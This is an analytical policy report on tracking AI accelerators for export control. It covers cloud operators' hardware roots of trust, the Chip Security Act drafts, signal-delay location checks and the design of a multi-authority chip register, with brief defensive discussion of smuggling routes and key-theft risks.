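Epoch AI doesn't seem to publish a combined figure for Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Google has 25% and the other four companies share 46%. If Microsoft and Amazon have half of that 46%, the three operators would hold about 48%. The true figure is unlikely to be much below 40%, because Epoch AI names Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon as the four largest owners, with Google first. Even if Meta matched Google's 25%, Microsoft and Amazon would have at least 14% between them, which would bring the three operators to 39%.

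| Owner | Approximate share of AI computing power | Does Titan, Cerberus or Nitro cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 25% | Probably, though most of it is TPUs |
| Microsoft and Amazon | 23% if they hold half of the other four's share, and at least 14% | Probably the servers, less clearly the accelerators |
| Meta and Oracle | The rest of the 71% | No, whatever security hardware they have of their own |
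| Everyone else, including smaller clouds, Chinese companies and AI companies that own chips | 29% | No, apart from any operator hardware they have bought or host |

Epoch AI has no definitive breakdown of the last group, so we can't tell how much governments or resellers hold.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, so much of its work probably runs on servers with an operator anchor. OpenAI rents from Microsoft, but also from Oracle and CoreWeave. Microsoft rents some capacity from "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI, and rents it to its own customers. An Azure customer's GPU could therefore be in a server that Microsoft doesn't own, and it isn't clear that such a server would have a Cerberus chip.

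The operators' hardware covers a smaller share of NVIDIA's GPUs than of AI chips as a whole. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, NVIDIA has disclosed that its top four or five customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Those customers presumably include Meta, so the three operators probably buy less than half of NVIDIA's data-centre products by value. This matters because the reported smuggling cases involve NVIDIA's chips.

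### Where smuggled chips come from

Epoch AI's Chinese total excludes smuggled chips, but individual cases give some idea of the scale. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* (2025) cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of NVIDIA chips had reached China in three months. At an assumed price of $40,000 each, that would be 25,000 chips.

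Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), told Transformer how GPUs are usually smuggled into China. A shell company or distributor legally imports them into Malaysia or another third country, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. A shipment can range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000.

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* reports that Huang acknowledged to US senators on 3 December 2026 that smugglers were taking computers with NVIDIA chips into China (Faisal, 2026).

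Few smuggled chips were probably ever part of the three operators' fleets. On Grunewald's route, the chips leave legal trade before any of the operators installs them, and none of Transformer's examples involves a server from their data centres. Even a legitimate chip spends some time outside the coverage of an operator's root of trust, because chipmakers often deliver to a server assembler first and, according to Epoch AI, installation can take weeks or months after the finished hardware arrives.

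A missing operator certificate is therefore only a weak sign of smuggling. If a register listed 10 million accelerators, and the three operators had certified half of them while smugglers had diverted 200,000 of the others, 4% of the uncertified chips would be diverted, compared with 2% of all chips. The other 4.8 million uncertified chips would be legitimate. Operator identities would help more with planning inspections, because inspectors could spend less time on fleets with good evidence and more on resellers and small clouds.

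They also cannot detect misuse that doesn't involve moving the chip. A company in China can rent GPUs in another country over the internet, and every certificate and location record would still be correct. The US Department of Commerce has separate rules on remote access, which NVIDIA says it is applying worldwide.

### When the operator designed the chip

When a cloud operator signs for an NVIDIA GPU, its signature and the chipmaker's come from two different companies. Google designs the TPU, signs for the security hardware and controls the building, so two certificates for a TPU could both come from Google. The same problem arises with Trainium in Amazon's servers and with Maia, Microsoft's own AI chip.

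This removes about 19% of the world's AI computing power (three quarters of Google's 25%) from the estimated 48%, leaving 29% for which an operator could add a signature independent of the chip's designer. Amazon's own chips reduce the figure further. The effect of Maia is unknown because Epoch AI's list of chips doesn't include it.

A keeper could look for a second source outside the certificates. Epoch AI estimates TPU numbers mainly from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies the chips to Google. Broadcom's delivery records could show whether Google had declared roughly the right number of TPUs, but not which TPU was in which server. The AMD host processor in Google's TPU 8tx system adds an independent signature, but AMD can't know how many TPUs Google has made.

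### Operators' hardware in other companies' buildings

An operator's signature is most useful as evidence of a chip's location when the operator also guards the building. This evidence is becoming less reliable as operators sell their accelerators or install them in customers' buildings. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026. Google intends to let some customers install the TPU 8tx in their own data centres, and Amazon already puts some of its hardware in customers' buildings.

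Once a TPU is sold, Google's signature on it, like NVIDIA's on a GPU, can show that the chip is genuine but not where it is.

However, a sale can also restore the missing second authority, because the buyer is a separate company that can sign its own inventory of the TPUs it holds while Google still vouches for the chips. For each TPU, the register needs to record whether Google signed as the designer, the holder or both, since the same Google root certificate might appear in all three cases.

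Shared buildings are harder to classify. Epoch AI assigns ownership informally and notes that a data-centre developer or outside investors may own part of the computing power it attributes to a technology company. An auditor should ask who employs the technicians, who can open the racks and who approves the removal of hardware.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

US lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of AI chips, and have since revised it considerably. It was not law as of 5 December 2026, but congressional leaders had agreed to put it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's report that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had backed the chip measures for the first time. Faisal describes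 Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. Negotiators had not yet released the final text.

The most detailed recent wording is in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered to the defence bill in June. AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025) reproduces the original wording. The final version may differ from both.

| | Original bill, May 2025 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
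|---|---|---|
| What Commerce must require | Location verification on each covered product before export | A mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted the product |
| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | One year |
| How broad the choice is | Any software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanism that verifies location | Audits, company attestations, signal-delay checks or other methods that Commerce accepts |
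| Who reports problems | Holders of export licences | Commerce may add a reporting duty in its final rule |
| Who supplies data for Commerce's record of chips | Holders of export licences | Anyone involved in design, manufacture, sale, physical security, oversight, distribution, export or licensed transfer |

Under the amendment, the Secretary of Commerce would have 210 days to report to Congress on suitable mechanisms, 270 days to propose regulations and a year to finish them. The regulations would then specify which companies have to do what. Companies that only fabricate chips would be exempt from the security requirements, though Commerce could apparently still ask them for information.

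The amendment covers AI chips and computers in certain export-control categories when they go to or move within a foreign country. It excludes ordinary CPUs, network switches and all products inside the United States. If Google shipped its own TPUs to its data centre abroad, that would presumably count as an export. Epoch AI doesn't track where companies keep their chips, so its figures can't show how much of the three operators' fleets the Act would cover.

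The amendment also permits, but does not require, Commerce to keep a record of the location and current user of every covered product. Such a record would effectively be a chip register.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March, which called for reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". Huizenga's June text instead calls for verification consistent with the Commerce Department's own recommendations, which gives the department more room to choose a weak method.

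### Could an operator's attestation count?

Under Huizenga's definition, an operator's attestation could count as a chip security mechanism if the operator is a company headquartered in the United States, or a subsidiary of one, and periodically confirms that all its covered products "are accounted for". Google, Microsoft and Amazon all have their headquarters in the United States.

The second condition concerns custody. The company must verifiably certify that it maintains "continuous and sufficiently secure control" of the chips, along with their operation, repair and disposal. It may use outside repairers only under its direct supervision. Commerce decides whether the company has met this condition, and might reach different answers for different arrangements:

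| Arrangement outside the United States | Who has custody | Whose attestation might count? |
|---|---|---|
| Google's TPUs in Google's own data centre | Google | Google's |
| Amazon's servers in a customer's building | Amazon and the customer, in some combination | Amazon's, if it can show enough control |
| TPUs that a US AI company has bought and installed | The buyer | The buyer's |
| GPUs that Microsoft rents from a foreign neocloud | The neocloud | The neocloud's, if Commerce considers it reliable |

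The last row shows a gap in the text, which doesn't make clear who would certify control of a foreign neocloud's chips. Commerce may accept attestations from other entities it finds reliable, but the custody condition mentions only US-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries.

"Attestation" in the amendment means a company's statement, not a cryptographic reply from a device. An operator could apparently satisfy the definition without Titan, Cerberus or Nitro. A valid signature from one of them wouldn't be enough, because it doesn't account for every accelerator. The word "verifiably" gives Commerce room to require a signed inventory and fresh replies from the GPUs, checked against purchase and disposal records. Without these checks, Commerce would be relying on operators to vouch for themselves.

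### Locating a chip by signal delay

Another mechanism in the amendment is "ping-based location verification". A landmark server at a known place sends a fresh challenge to the chip, which signs a reply with its own key, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. No signal travels faster than light, so

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2

If a chip answers a landmark's challenge in 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,500 kilometres of the landmark. Each millisecond of unexplained delay adds 150 kilometres to that limit, so the chip's signing time has to be short or very predictable. Relaying the challenge to a GPU in a distant building defeats an ordinary check, but it works less well here because the added delay makes the GPU seem further away. The method usually assumes that the key never leaves the accelerator. If a smuggler copied the key, another machine near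 the landmark could reply while the real GPU was in China. A key in the operator's root of trust would locate only the motherboard.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is often enough to identify a country but not a building. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million in total. A demonstration with H100s used servers from Google's cloud instead. Using cloud servers would save money, but a keeper auditing Google shouldn't rely on landmarks that Google runs.

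NVIDIA already offers a related service called Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in 2025 as an optional tool. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, it uses data from the servers and communication delays to judge whether GPUs are where they should be. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool, so that they can verify the identity and location of their products for government audits, but it gave no starting date. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far.

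The new requirement concerns a part of the market that Titan, Cerberus and Nitro mostly don't cover. But a shell company that plans to disappear has little reason to install the software that reports a GPU's location. NVIDIA would need to notice that a GPU isn't reporting and follow up, perhaps through the visits it already makes to customers' sites after delivery.

### The dispute over feasibility

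Supporters of the Act want a check that continues after export. Senator Elizabeth Warren said "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged" to show which country it goes to. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, has too few resources to track every shipment through chains of distributors.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Critics also worry that foreign buyers will distrust tracked chips and turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. The June amendment partly addresses these concerns by giving companies more time and not directing Commerce to require kill switches or physical changes to hardware for location checks.

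Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, gave a different account. He told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had said in technical discussions that the company could implement the measures. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. Still, NVIDIA's decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes it harder to argue that no form of tracking is practical.

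Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, argues that the Act is too lenient because it allows "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice. A company could therefore move chips before the inspectors arrived. Periodic attestations would have the same weakness if operators knew the dates in advance. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with a check of the licence before the chip could connect.

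## Entering several certificate authorities in one register

One GPU may have certificates from its chipmaker, the operator that bought it and a later buyer. The register's keeper has to decide which of these certificates to require, and how to store them so that they are all linked to the same chip.

### How 10,000 GPUs become 20,000 entries

Suppose an operator registers 10,000 GPUs, each with a chipmaker's certificate and an operator certificate. A register that opens an entry for every certificate will have 20,000 entries. Filing by public key doesn't remove the duplicates, because the operator has probably certified each GPU's LDevID key, while the chipmaker certified its IDevID key. If the operator then sells 500 of the GPUs and the buyer issues its own certificates, those 500 have three entries each and the total rises to 20,500.

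An inflated register can hide missing chips. If smugglers took 2,000 of the original 10,000 GPUs, the other 8,000 would still account for 16,000 entries. An inspector who compared that figure with purchase records for 10,000 GPUs would see no shortage.

Even a register that accepts certificates from only one company may have more than one entry per product. NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* lists two separate roots of trust in a single BlueField network card, one for its processor and network parts and one for its management controller.

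The register's keeper also has to define "one chip", because NVIDIA's B200 is two pieces of silicon in one package. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, detected the join from software because reaching memory on the far side took about 30 clock cycles longer. The sensible unit is the package the chipmaker sells, with one identity key chosen to represent it.

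### One row per chip

The chipmaker's identity is the best permanent key for a row because it exists before anyone buys the chip, stays with the chip after resale, and is present even in chips that no operator has enrolled. The row can then list operator certificates as dated claims of custody.

Other proposals describe similar records but don't divide the work between certificates in this way. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a registry that tracks each chip from fabrication to destruction, and compares it to nuclear material accounting. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that owners register chips and their locations with a central regulator and update the entry at every sale. It rates this as highly feasible in under a year.

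Here is what the row might contain for GPU C from the earlier example, if operator A bought it in 2027 and sold it to company B two years later:

| Field | Entry for GPU C | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent key | A hash of C's IDevID public key | The keeper, from the chipmaker's certificate |
| Factory evidence | The certificate chain, its root, the date it arrived and the result of a revocation check | The chipmaker and the keeper |
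| Custody claim | A as owner, 3 March 2027 to 10 June 2029, with A's certificate for C's LDevID key | A |
| Custody claim | B as owner from 12 June 2029, with B's certificate | B |
| Proof of link, one for each claim | C's own signature connecting the certified key to the permanent key | C |
| Place | Server, position and site, with the evidence for each | The holder or an inspector |
| Last challenge | The date, the nonce and the keys that answered | The keeper |
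| Later identities | Any replacement for the permanent key, signed with the old one | C |

The permanent key should be a hash of the public key, not of the certificate, because the chipmaker may issue a new certificate for the same key.

The proof of link matters most, because without it an operator could attach a certificate for any key to C's row. As proof, the keeper can use the LDevID certificate that C's IDevID key has signed, or ask C for an envelope-signed request that contains the keeper's own nonce. The Open Compute Project's draft also defines codes that a device can put in the envelope to show what the certified key depends on: random bits from the owner, the first changeable firmware, later firmware, or a key that the owner installed. The row should include these codes so that the keeper knows whether a firmware update will stop a certificate from working, and doesn't mistake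 the update for a theft.

Industrial automation has a partial precedent. OPC Foundation's *5.1 Device Identity* requires every device to have a certificate that proves its origin. According to OPC Foundation's *5 Identities*, a company that builds the device into a larger machine may add a certificate that contains both the device's permanent identifier and the machine's, so anyone who reads it can see which device it concerns. An operator could likewise put the chipmaker's identifier for C in its own certificate. This would make matching easier, but the keeper would still need C's signature, because the identifier is only a name that the operator typed in.

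Four rules keep the count right:

1. A new row opens only for an identity key that a chipmaker has certified and that the register doesn't already hold.
2. An operator certificate without a proof of link goes on a list of unmatched certificates and adds nothing to the count.
3. A chip has one current owner, though a tenant's claim can run alongside the owner's.
4. The number of chips is the number of rows that nobody has closed.

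Under these rules, the GPUs in the example have 10,000 rows and 10,500 custody claims.

A chip that can change its factory identity would break the scheme. CHIPS Alliance (2026) lists a talk by two Microsoft engineers, Karabulut and Mhatre, on letting chips with Caliptra regenerate their certificate chains from secrets inside the chip. Each refresh would produce a "cryptographically isolated identity". This protects against a thief who has the old keys, but it could also make an old chip look new. If the refresh replaces the key that the register uses, the chip has to sign the new key with the old one before discarding the old one.

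Some accelerators have no identity key that an outsider can challenge. The register's keeper can enter them provisionally, based on a serial number and an inspection, and should report their total separately.

### Four ways to arrange the signatures

A register that relies on chipmakers alone covers the most hardware. It includes stock held by resellers and small clouds, which are probably the source of most smuggled chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025.

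A chipmaker also has little reason to lie about a particular chip while the chip is still in the factory and has no buyer. Its interests may change later, since it earns money from sales whether or not the buyer is honest. A register's keeper shouldn't count on chipmakers to volunteer everything they could do about diversion, given Representative Bill Foster's account in Newsroom America of what NVIDIA told him privately about tracking.

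Checking a chipmaker's certificates is fairly easy. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* describes an online service that reports in real time whether a device certificate is still good. However, the query identifies the certificate, so NVIDIA could learn which GPU the keeper is checking and when, which is a problem before a surprise inspection. NVIDIA's sample command also includes an option that skips checking the signature on the reply. A keeper who copies the command should remove that option.

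An operator-only register works best inside the operator's own buildings. The operator knows which server holds each GPU and who removed the last one, and a single root can cover every make of chip it owns. But the three big operators hold only about half of the world's AI computing power, and a chip that smugglers divert before delivery would never appear in the register. Operators also have the most to gain from a false entry, or more likely from a missing one. Each operator has its own root and its own standards for issuing certificates, so the keeper's work grows with the number of operators. The keeper could manage three operators, but not hundreds of small clouds.

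Using both means relying on the chipmaker to identify the chip and on the operator to identify who has it. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) argues that collusion is less likely when the vendor and the cloud operator are separate companies, and notes that this is changing as operators make their own chips. For a Google TPU in a Google data centre, both signatures come from Google. Requiring both signatures for every chip would also fail, because a small company with twenty GPUs may have no certificate authority. The strongest form of the register requires the chipmaker's identity for every chip and adds an operator's claim where there is one.

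The last option is a neutral body that examines the evidence and countersigns it. The mobile phone industry has something like this for eSIMs, the built-in chips that replace removable SIM cards. Its association, the GSMA, has a shared certificate issuer. According to GSMA answers published by Security Explorations, a security research company, every maker of these chips must complete a certification process before the issuer will sign the maker's own certificate authority. Makers still sign for their own chips, and phone networks can check all the chips against the shared root. GSMA's *eSIM Certificates* links to the rules for issuing certificates and the criteria for becoming an issuer. A neutral body for AI chips would need to publish its own versions of both.

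The eSIM system also shows that a key stolen from one chip can expose data from several networks. Security Explorations' *eSIM security* reports that its researchers extracted the certificate and private key from a chip made by Kigen, which confirmed the proof in March 2025. With these, they downloaded decrypted eSIM profiles from nine networks, including AT&T, Vodafone and China Mobile. They didn't need to steal the root key, because the networks accepted the chip's key as coming from a certified maker. Certification hadn't prevented the theft.

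A register would limit the damage from such a theft better, because it looks up individual keys. A thief with C's key could impersonate C but not create a second row. Theft of the neutral body's own signing key would be much worse if the body signed device certificates. The body should therefore countersign dated register entries instead, which would also avoid giving every chip another identity.

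No such body exists for AI chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) suggests that auditors accredited by the US export control agency could carry out checks, but there is no accreditation system yet. The closest equivalent in operation is the Proof of Cloud Alliance, which covers server processors.

| | Chipmaker only | Operator only | Both | Neutral countersigner |
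|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every chip with a factory identity | Chips that an operator has enrolled | Identity for all, custody for some | Whatever the body has time to examine |
| Incentive to misstate | Low at the factory, higher after diversion | High, especially by omission | Lower if the companies are separate | Depends on who pays the body |
| If someone steals one root key | Forged new chips of that make | False claims of custody for that operator | One half of the evidence remains | False entries for any make or holder |
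| Cost to the verifier | A few roots and a revocation check | One root and one set of rules per operator | Both of these, and a proof of link | Low for readers, high for the body |

Signatures from both the chip maker and the cloud company are the best basis for a large register. A neutral inspector's countersignature is most useful where the two are the same company, so the inspector's time is better spent on a sample of TPUs in Google's buildings than on GPUs for which NVIDIA and Google have each signed.

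### Accept either root, or require both?

Suppose each root has a 1% chance per year that someone compromises it. The 1% is only an assumption for the arithmetic. If the register accepts a new chip with a certificate from either root, a forger needs to compromise just one. If it requires both, the forger needs the pair. When the two failures are independent, the yearly chances are

either root: 1 − (1 − 0.01)² = 1.99%

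both roots: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01%

That is roughly one bad year in 50 compared with one in 10,000.

The gap matters more in a register with many authorities. With three chipmakers and 20 operators, accepting any one of the 23 roots gives a forger a 1 − 0.99²³ chance, or about 21% a year. If the register requires one chipmaker and one operator, the forger needs at least one of the three and at least one of the 20:

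(1 − 0.99³) × (1 − 0.99²⁰) = 0.54%

These figures apply mainly to new chips, because the keeper can check a chip already in the register against its stored public key.

In practice, failures aren't fully independent. An operator relies on the chipmaker's certificate when it issues its own, so a forgery that gets past the operator at that point will have both certificates. Both of C's keys are also stored inside the chip, so an attacker who takes it over may be able to sign with either one without compromising any authority's root key.

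Companies increasingly share designs as well. For example, CHIPS Alliance (2025) names AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA as partners in Caliptra. A serious flaw in how Caliptra derives keys could undermine both the chipmaker's identity and the operator's. Separate companies may also use the same signature algorithm or be subject to a government that can compel them both.

A small shared risk changes the result a good deal. Suppose that each root still has a 1% chance of failing, but a tenth of that risk, 0.1%, comes from causes that bring down both. The chance of losing both is then about

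0.1% + (0.9% × 0.9%) ≈ 0.11%

which is eleven times the independent figure, though still far below 2%. When the two certificates come from one company with one signing system, the shared risk could be the whole 1%. Requiring both would then add almost nothing.

Rezabek and colleagues make a good case for combining roots anyway. In their design, if an attacker breaks the link to the operator's TPM, the chipmaker's attestation still protects the verifier as it ordinarily would. Adding a second requirement can hardly make forgery easier.

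It does make wrongful rejection more likely. Suppose each check fails by mistake for 0.5% of genuine GPUs in an audit, again as an assumption, and the mistakes are independent. With 10,000 GPUs:

| Rule | Share wrongly rejected | GPUs out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One particular check must pass | 0.5% | 50 |
| Both must pass | 1 − 0.995² ≈ 1% | About 100 |
| Either may pass | 0.005² = 0.0025% | Fewer than one |

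Mistakes of this kind are common enough to plan for. Google automatically stops a software rollout when attestation failures rise. The Trusted Computing Group warns that one bad signal can cause hardware worth millions to be wrongly rejected. It also says that a machine learning supercomputer with thousands of TPUs has almost no spare capacity, so widespread failures could idle the whole machine.

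The keeper doesn't have to apply one rule to every decision. A forged chip does the most harm when it enters the register, and a false alarm does the most harm when it removes a genuine one. A reasonable set of rules would be:

- To open a row, require the chipmaker's certificate and a fresh reply from the chip.
- To mark custody as confirmed, also require the operator's certificate, the proof of link and a fresh reply under the operator's certificate.
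- To keep an existing row in good standing, accept a fresh reply from either key, and investigate the one that failed.
- To close a row, require evidence of what happened to the chip. A failed check isn't enough.

The register would then rarely delete a real GPU because of a software bug, and a thief with one stolen root couldn't produce a new chip with confirmed custody.

### Why private interfaces are giving way

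A register keeper who accepts several certificate authorities would like to check them all with the same software. This is slowly becoming possible, partly because private interfaces have caused trouble for the operators themselves.

In a talk abstract that the Trusted Computing Group posted in October 2026, the Google engineers Chris Fenner and Jeff Andersen explain that only Google's infrastructure can use Titan's special features, through proprietary interfaces. This "presents a problem for Google when aiming to ingest off-the-shelf hardware". A server that Google buys may have a good root of trust from another company, but Google's systems can't query it the way they query a Titan. The engineers proposed adding commands to the TPM standard so that chips from many vendors could offer similar features.

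The abstract is probably several years older than the post. It promotes PINT, a Google project on open interfaces, and Google archived the public repository for *PINT (Platform Integrity)* in April 2024. But the proposal wasn't abandoned. In a description of another talk, Fenner and Andersen report that the latest revision of the TPM 2.0 specification adds commands that let a TPM attest to its own firmware, so that an operator can trust the TPM again after repairing even a severe flaw.

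*Platform Integrity Attestation at Scale* (Andersen, 2021) described Google's contributions to SPDM and to Redfish, a standard web interface for managing servers, that would let operators directly check roots of trust from many makers. Google Cloud says that DICE, TPM and SPDM now include changes that reflect its experience. OpenPRoT makes a commercial argument for standard interfaces, saying that custom ones can lock a customer into one supplier. At a conference in April 2026, engineers from AMD, Google and the firmware company 9elements presented a standard connector for plugging a root-of-trust module into a server's control board (CHIPS Alliance, 2026).

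Enrolment is also being standardised. For an October 2026 talk, Andersen and AMD's Fabrizio Damato wrote that SPDM had lacked the commands operators need to find a device's keys and install their own certificates, which forced them to build a separate integration for each vendor. The envelope-signed request, which Andersen and Damato call an Attested CSR, currently travels in messages that SPDM reserves for vendors' own use. They expect SPDM 1.5 to make it part of the standard. Support may still be uneven, because CHIPS Alliance marks the command for exporting such a request as optional in Caliptra.

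Amazon may be slower to join. CHIPS Alliance listed sessions from two Open Compute Project summits in 2026, and no Amazon engineers were among the speakers. A keeper will therefore probably need to treat Nitro separately for some time.

### One protocol, many authorities

Common protocols make certificates easier to collect, but they don't determine which signers to trust. A verifier can use SPDM to request the certificate chain in slot 0 or slot 2, then has to decide separately whether to trust that chain's root. Similarly, one scanner can read passports from most countries, but each country decides who gets its passport, and a border officer decides which passports to accept.

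The BlueField card's management controller uses SPDM and Redfish, so any client that implements those standards can request its certificates and send it a nonce. But NVIDIA supports only slot 0 through that interface, and slot 0 holds NVIDIA's own chain, so the interface exposes just one authority. A register keeper who queried the card this way wouldn't see an operator certificate in another slot, and might wrongly conclude that no operator had enrolled the card.

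Better protocols could even make double counting worse. Once any operator or tenant can enrol a GPU with a few standard commands, more of them will, and each GPU will have more certificates. The register's keeper will then need a stricter rule for matching certificates that belong to the same GPU, although fewer programs will be needed to read them.

### When the authorities disagree

The keeper should decide which authority to trust more on each question separately. A chipmaker is the better source on whether it made a chip, and an operator on who has the chip now. Neither can prove where the chip is by signature alone. Many conflicts disappear once the keeper separates these questions. For example, if the chipmaker's records show that it sold C to a distributor and the operator claims C today, both may be right.

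| What the keeper finds | Harmless explanation | Serious explanation | First step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chipmaker has revoked C's certificate, but the operator's still passes | The chipmaker is replacing a batch of certificates | Someone copied C's factory secret, or C escaped the shredder | Ask the chipmaker why it revoked the certificate |
| The operator has revoked its certificate, but C answers under the chipmaker's | A sale | A theft | Find out who forwarded the reply |
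| Two companies claim to own C | Late paperwork after a sale | One company is claiming a chip it doesn't have | Send each a different nonce at the same moment |
| An operator certificate has no valid link to the chip it is supposed to describe | A clerical error | The certified key is in another device | Ask for a new envelope-signed request |
| The operator lists C, but neither key answers | A software fault or a repair | C has gone | Try again after the fault is fixed, then inspect |

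The reason for a revocation can reverse the conclusion. If the chipmaker revoked C's certificate because someone copied factory secrets, the operator's certificate may be the better evidence, provided the operator had added its own random bits to C's fuses. If the chipmaker revoked it because a customer reported C as scrapped, a fresh reply under the operator's certificate suggests the report was false. The keeper should therefore store the reason with the revocation, and ask the chipmaker for it if none was given.

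When two companies claim chip C, the register's keeper should send each a different nonce and require C's signature over it within a short time. A company without C will fail unless it can forward the request to whoever has the chip. If both succeed, the keeper needs evidence that doesn't depend on either company's signature.

Avellar suggests checking signal delay first and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. Remote video is cheaper than a visit, but a company could stage it or generate it with AI. For a chip that two authorities dispute, a visit is usually worth the money.

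The physical behaviour of the chip may eventually provide another check. Alpay and Alpay wrote a program that measures how long each of a GPU's processing units takes to reach different parts of memory. The map of these times acts as a fingerprint and needs no key from the chipmaker or the operator. On one GPU running at full load for six hours, every map correlated with the first at above 0.9997. A simple classifier also told two GPUs apart without error.

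That result is less useful for a register than it sounds, because the two GPUs were different models, with 170 and 188 processing units. The test therefore doesn't show that the program could tell C from its replacement J. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge this and rely on earlier research for the claim that GPUs of the same model differ. They tested only five rented GPUs, and a six-hour run can't show whether a fingerprint lasts for years. A keeper could record fingerprints at enrolment as an experiment and inspect a chip when its fingerprint doesn't match, but shouldn't yet overrule a valid signature because of a mismatch.

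While a dispute is open, C's row should stay in the register with both claims and the date the conflict began. C counts once in the overall total and in neither company's confirmed total. The keeper also needs a deadline, perhaps 30 days, after which an inspection is compulsory. Otherwise an operator could leave awkward chips in dispute indefinitely.
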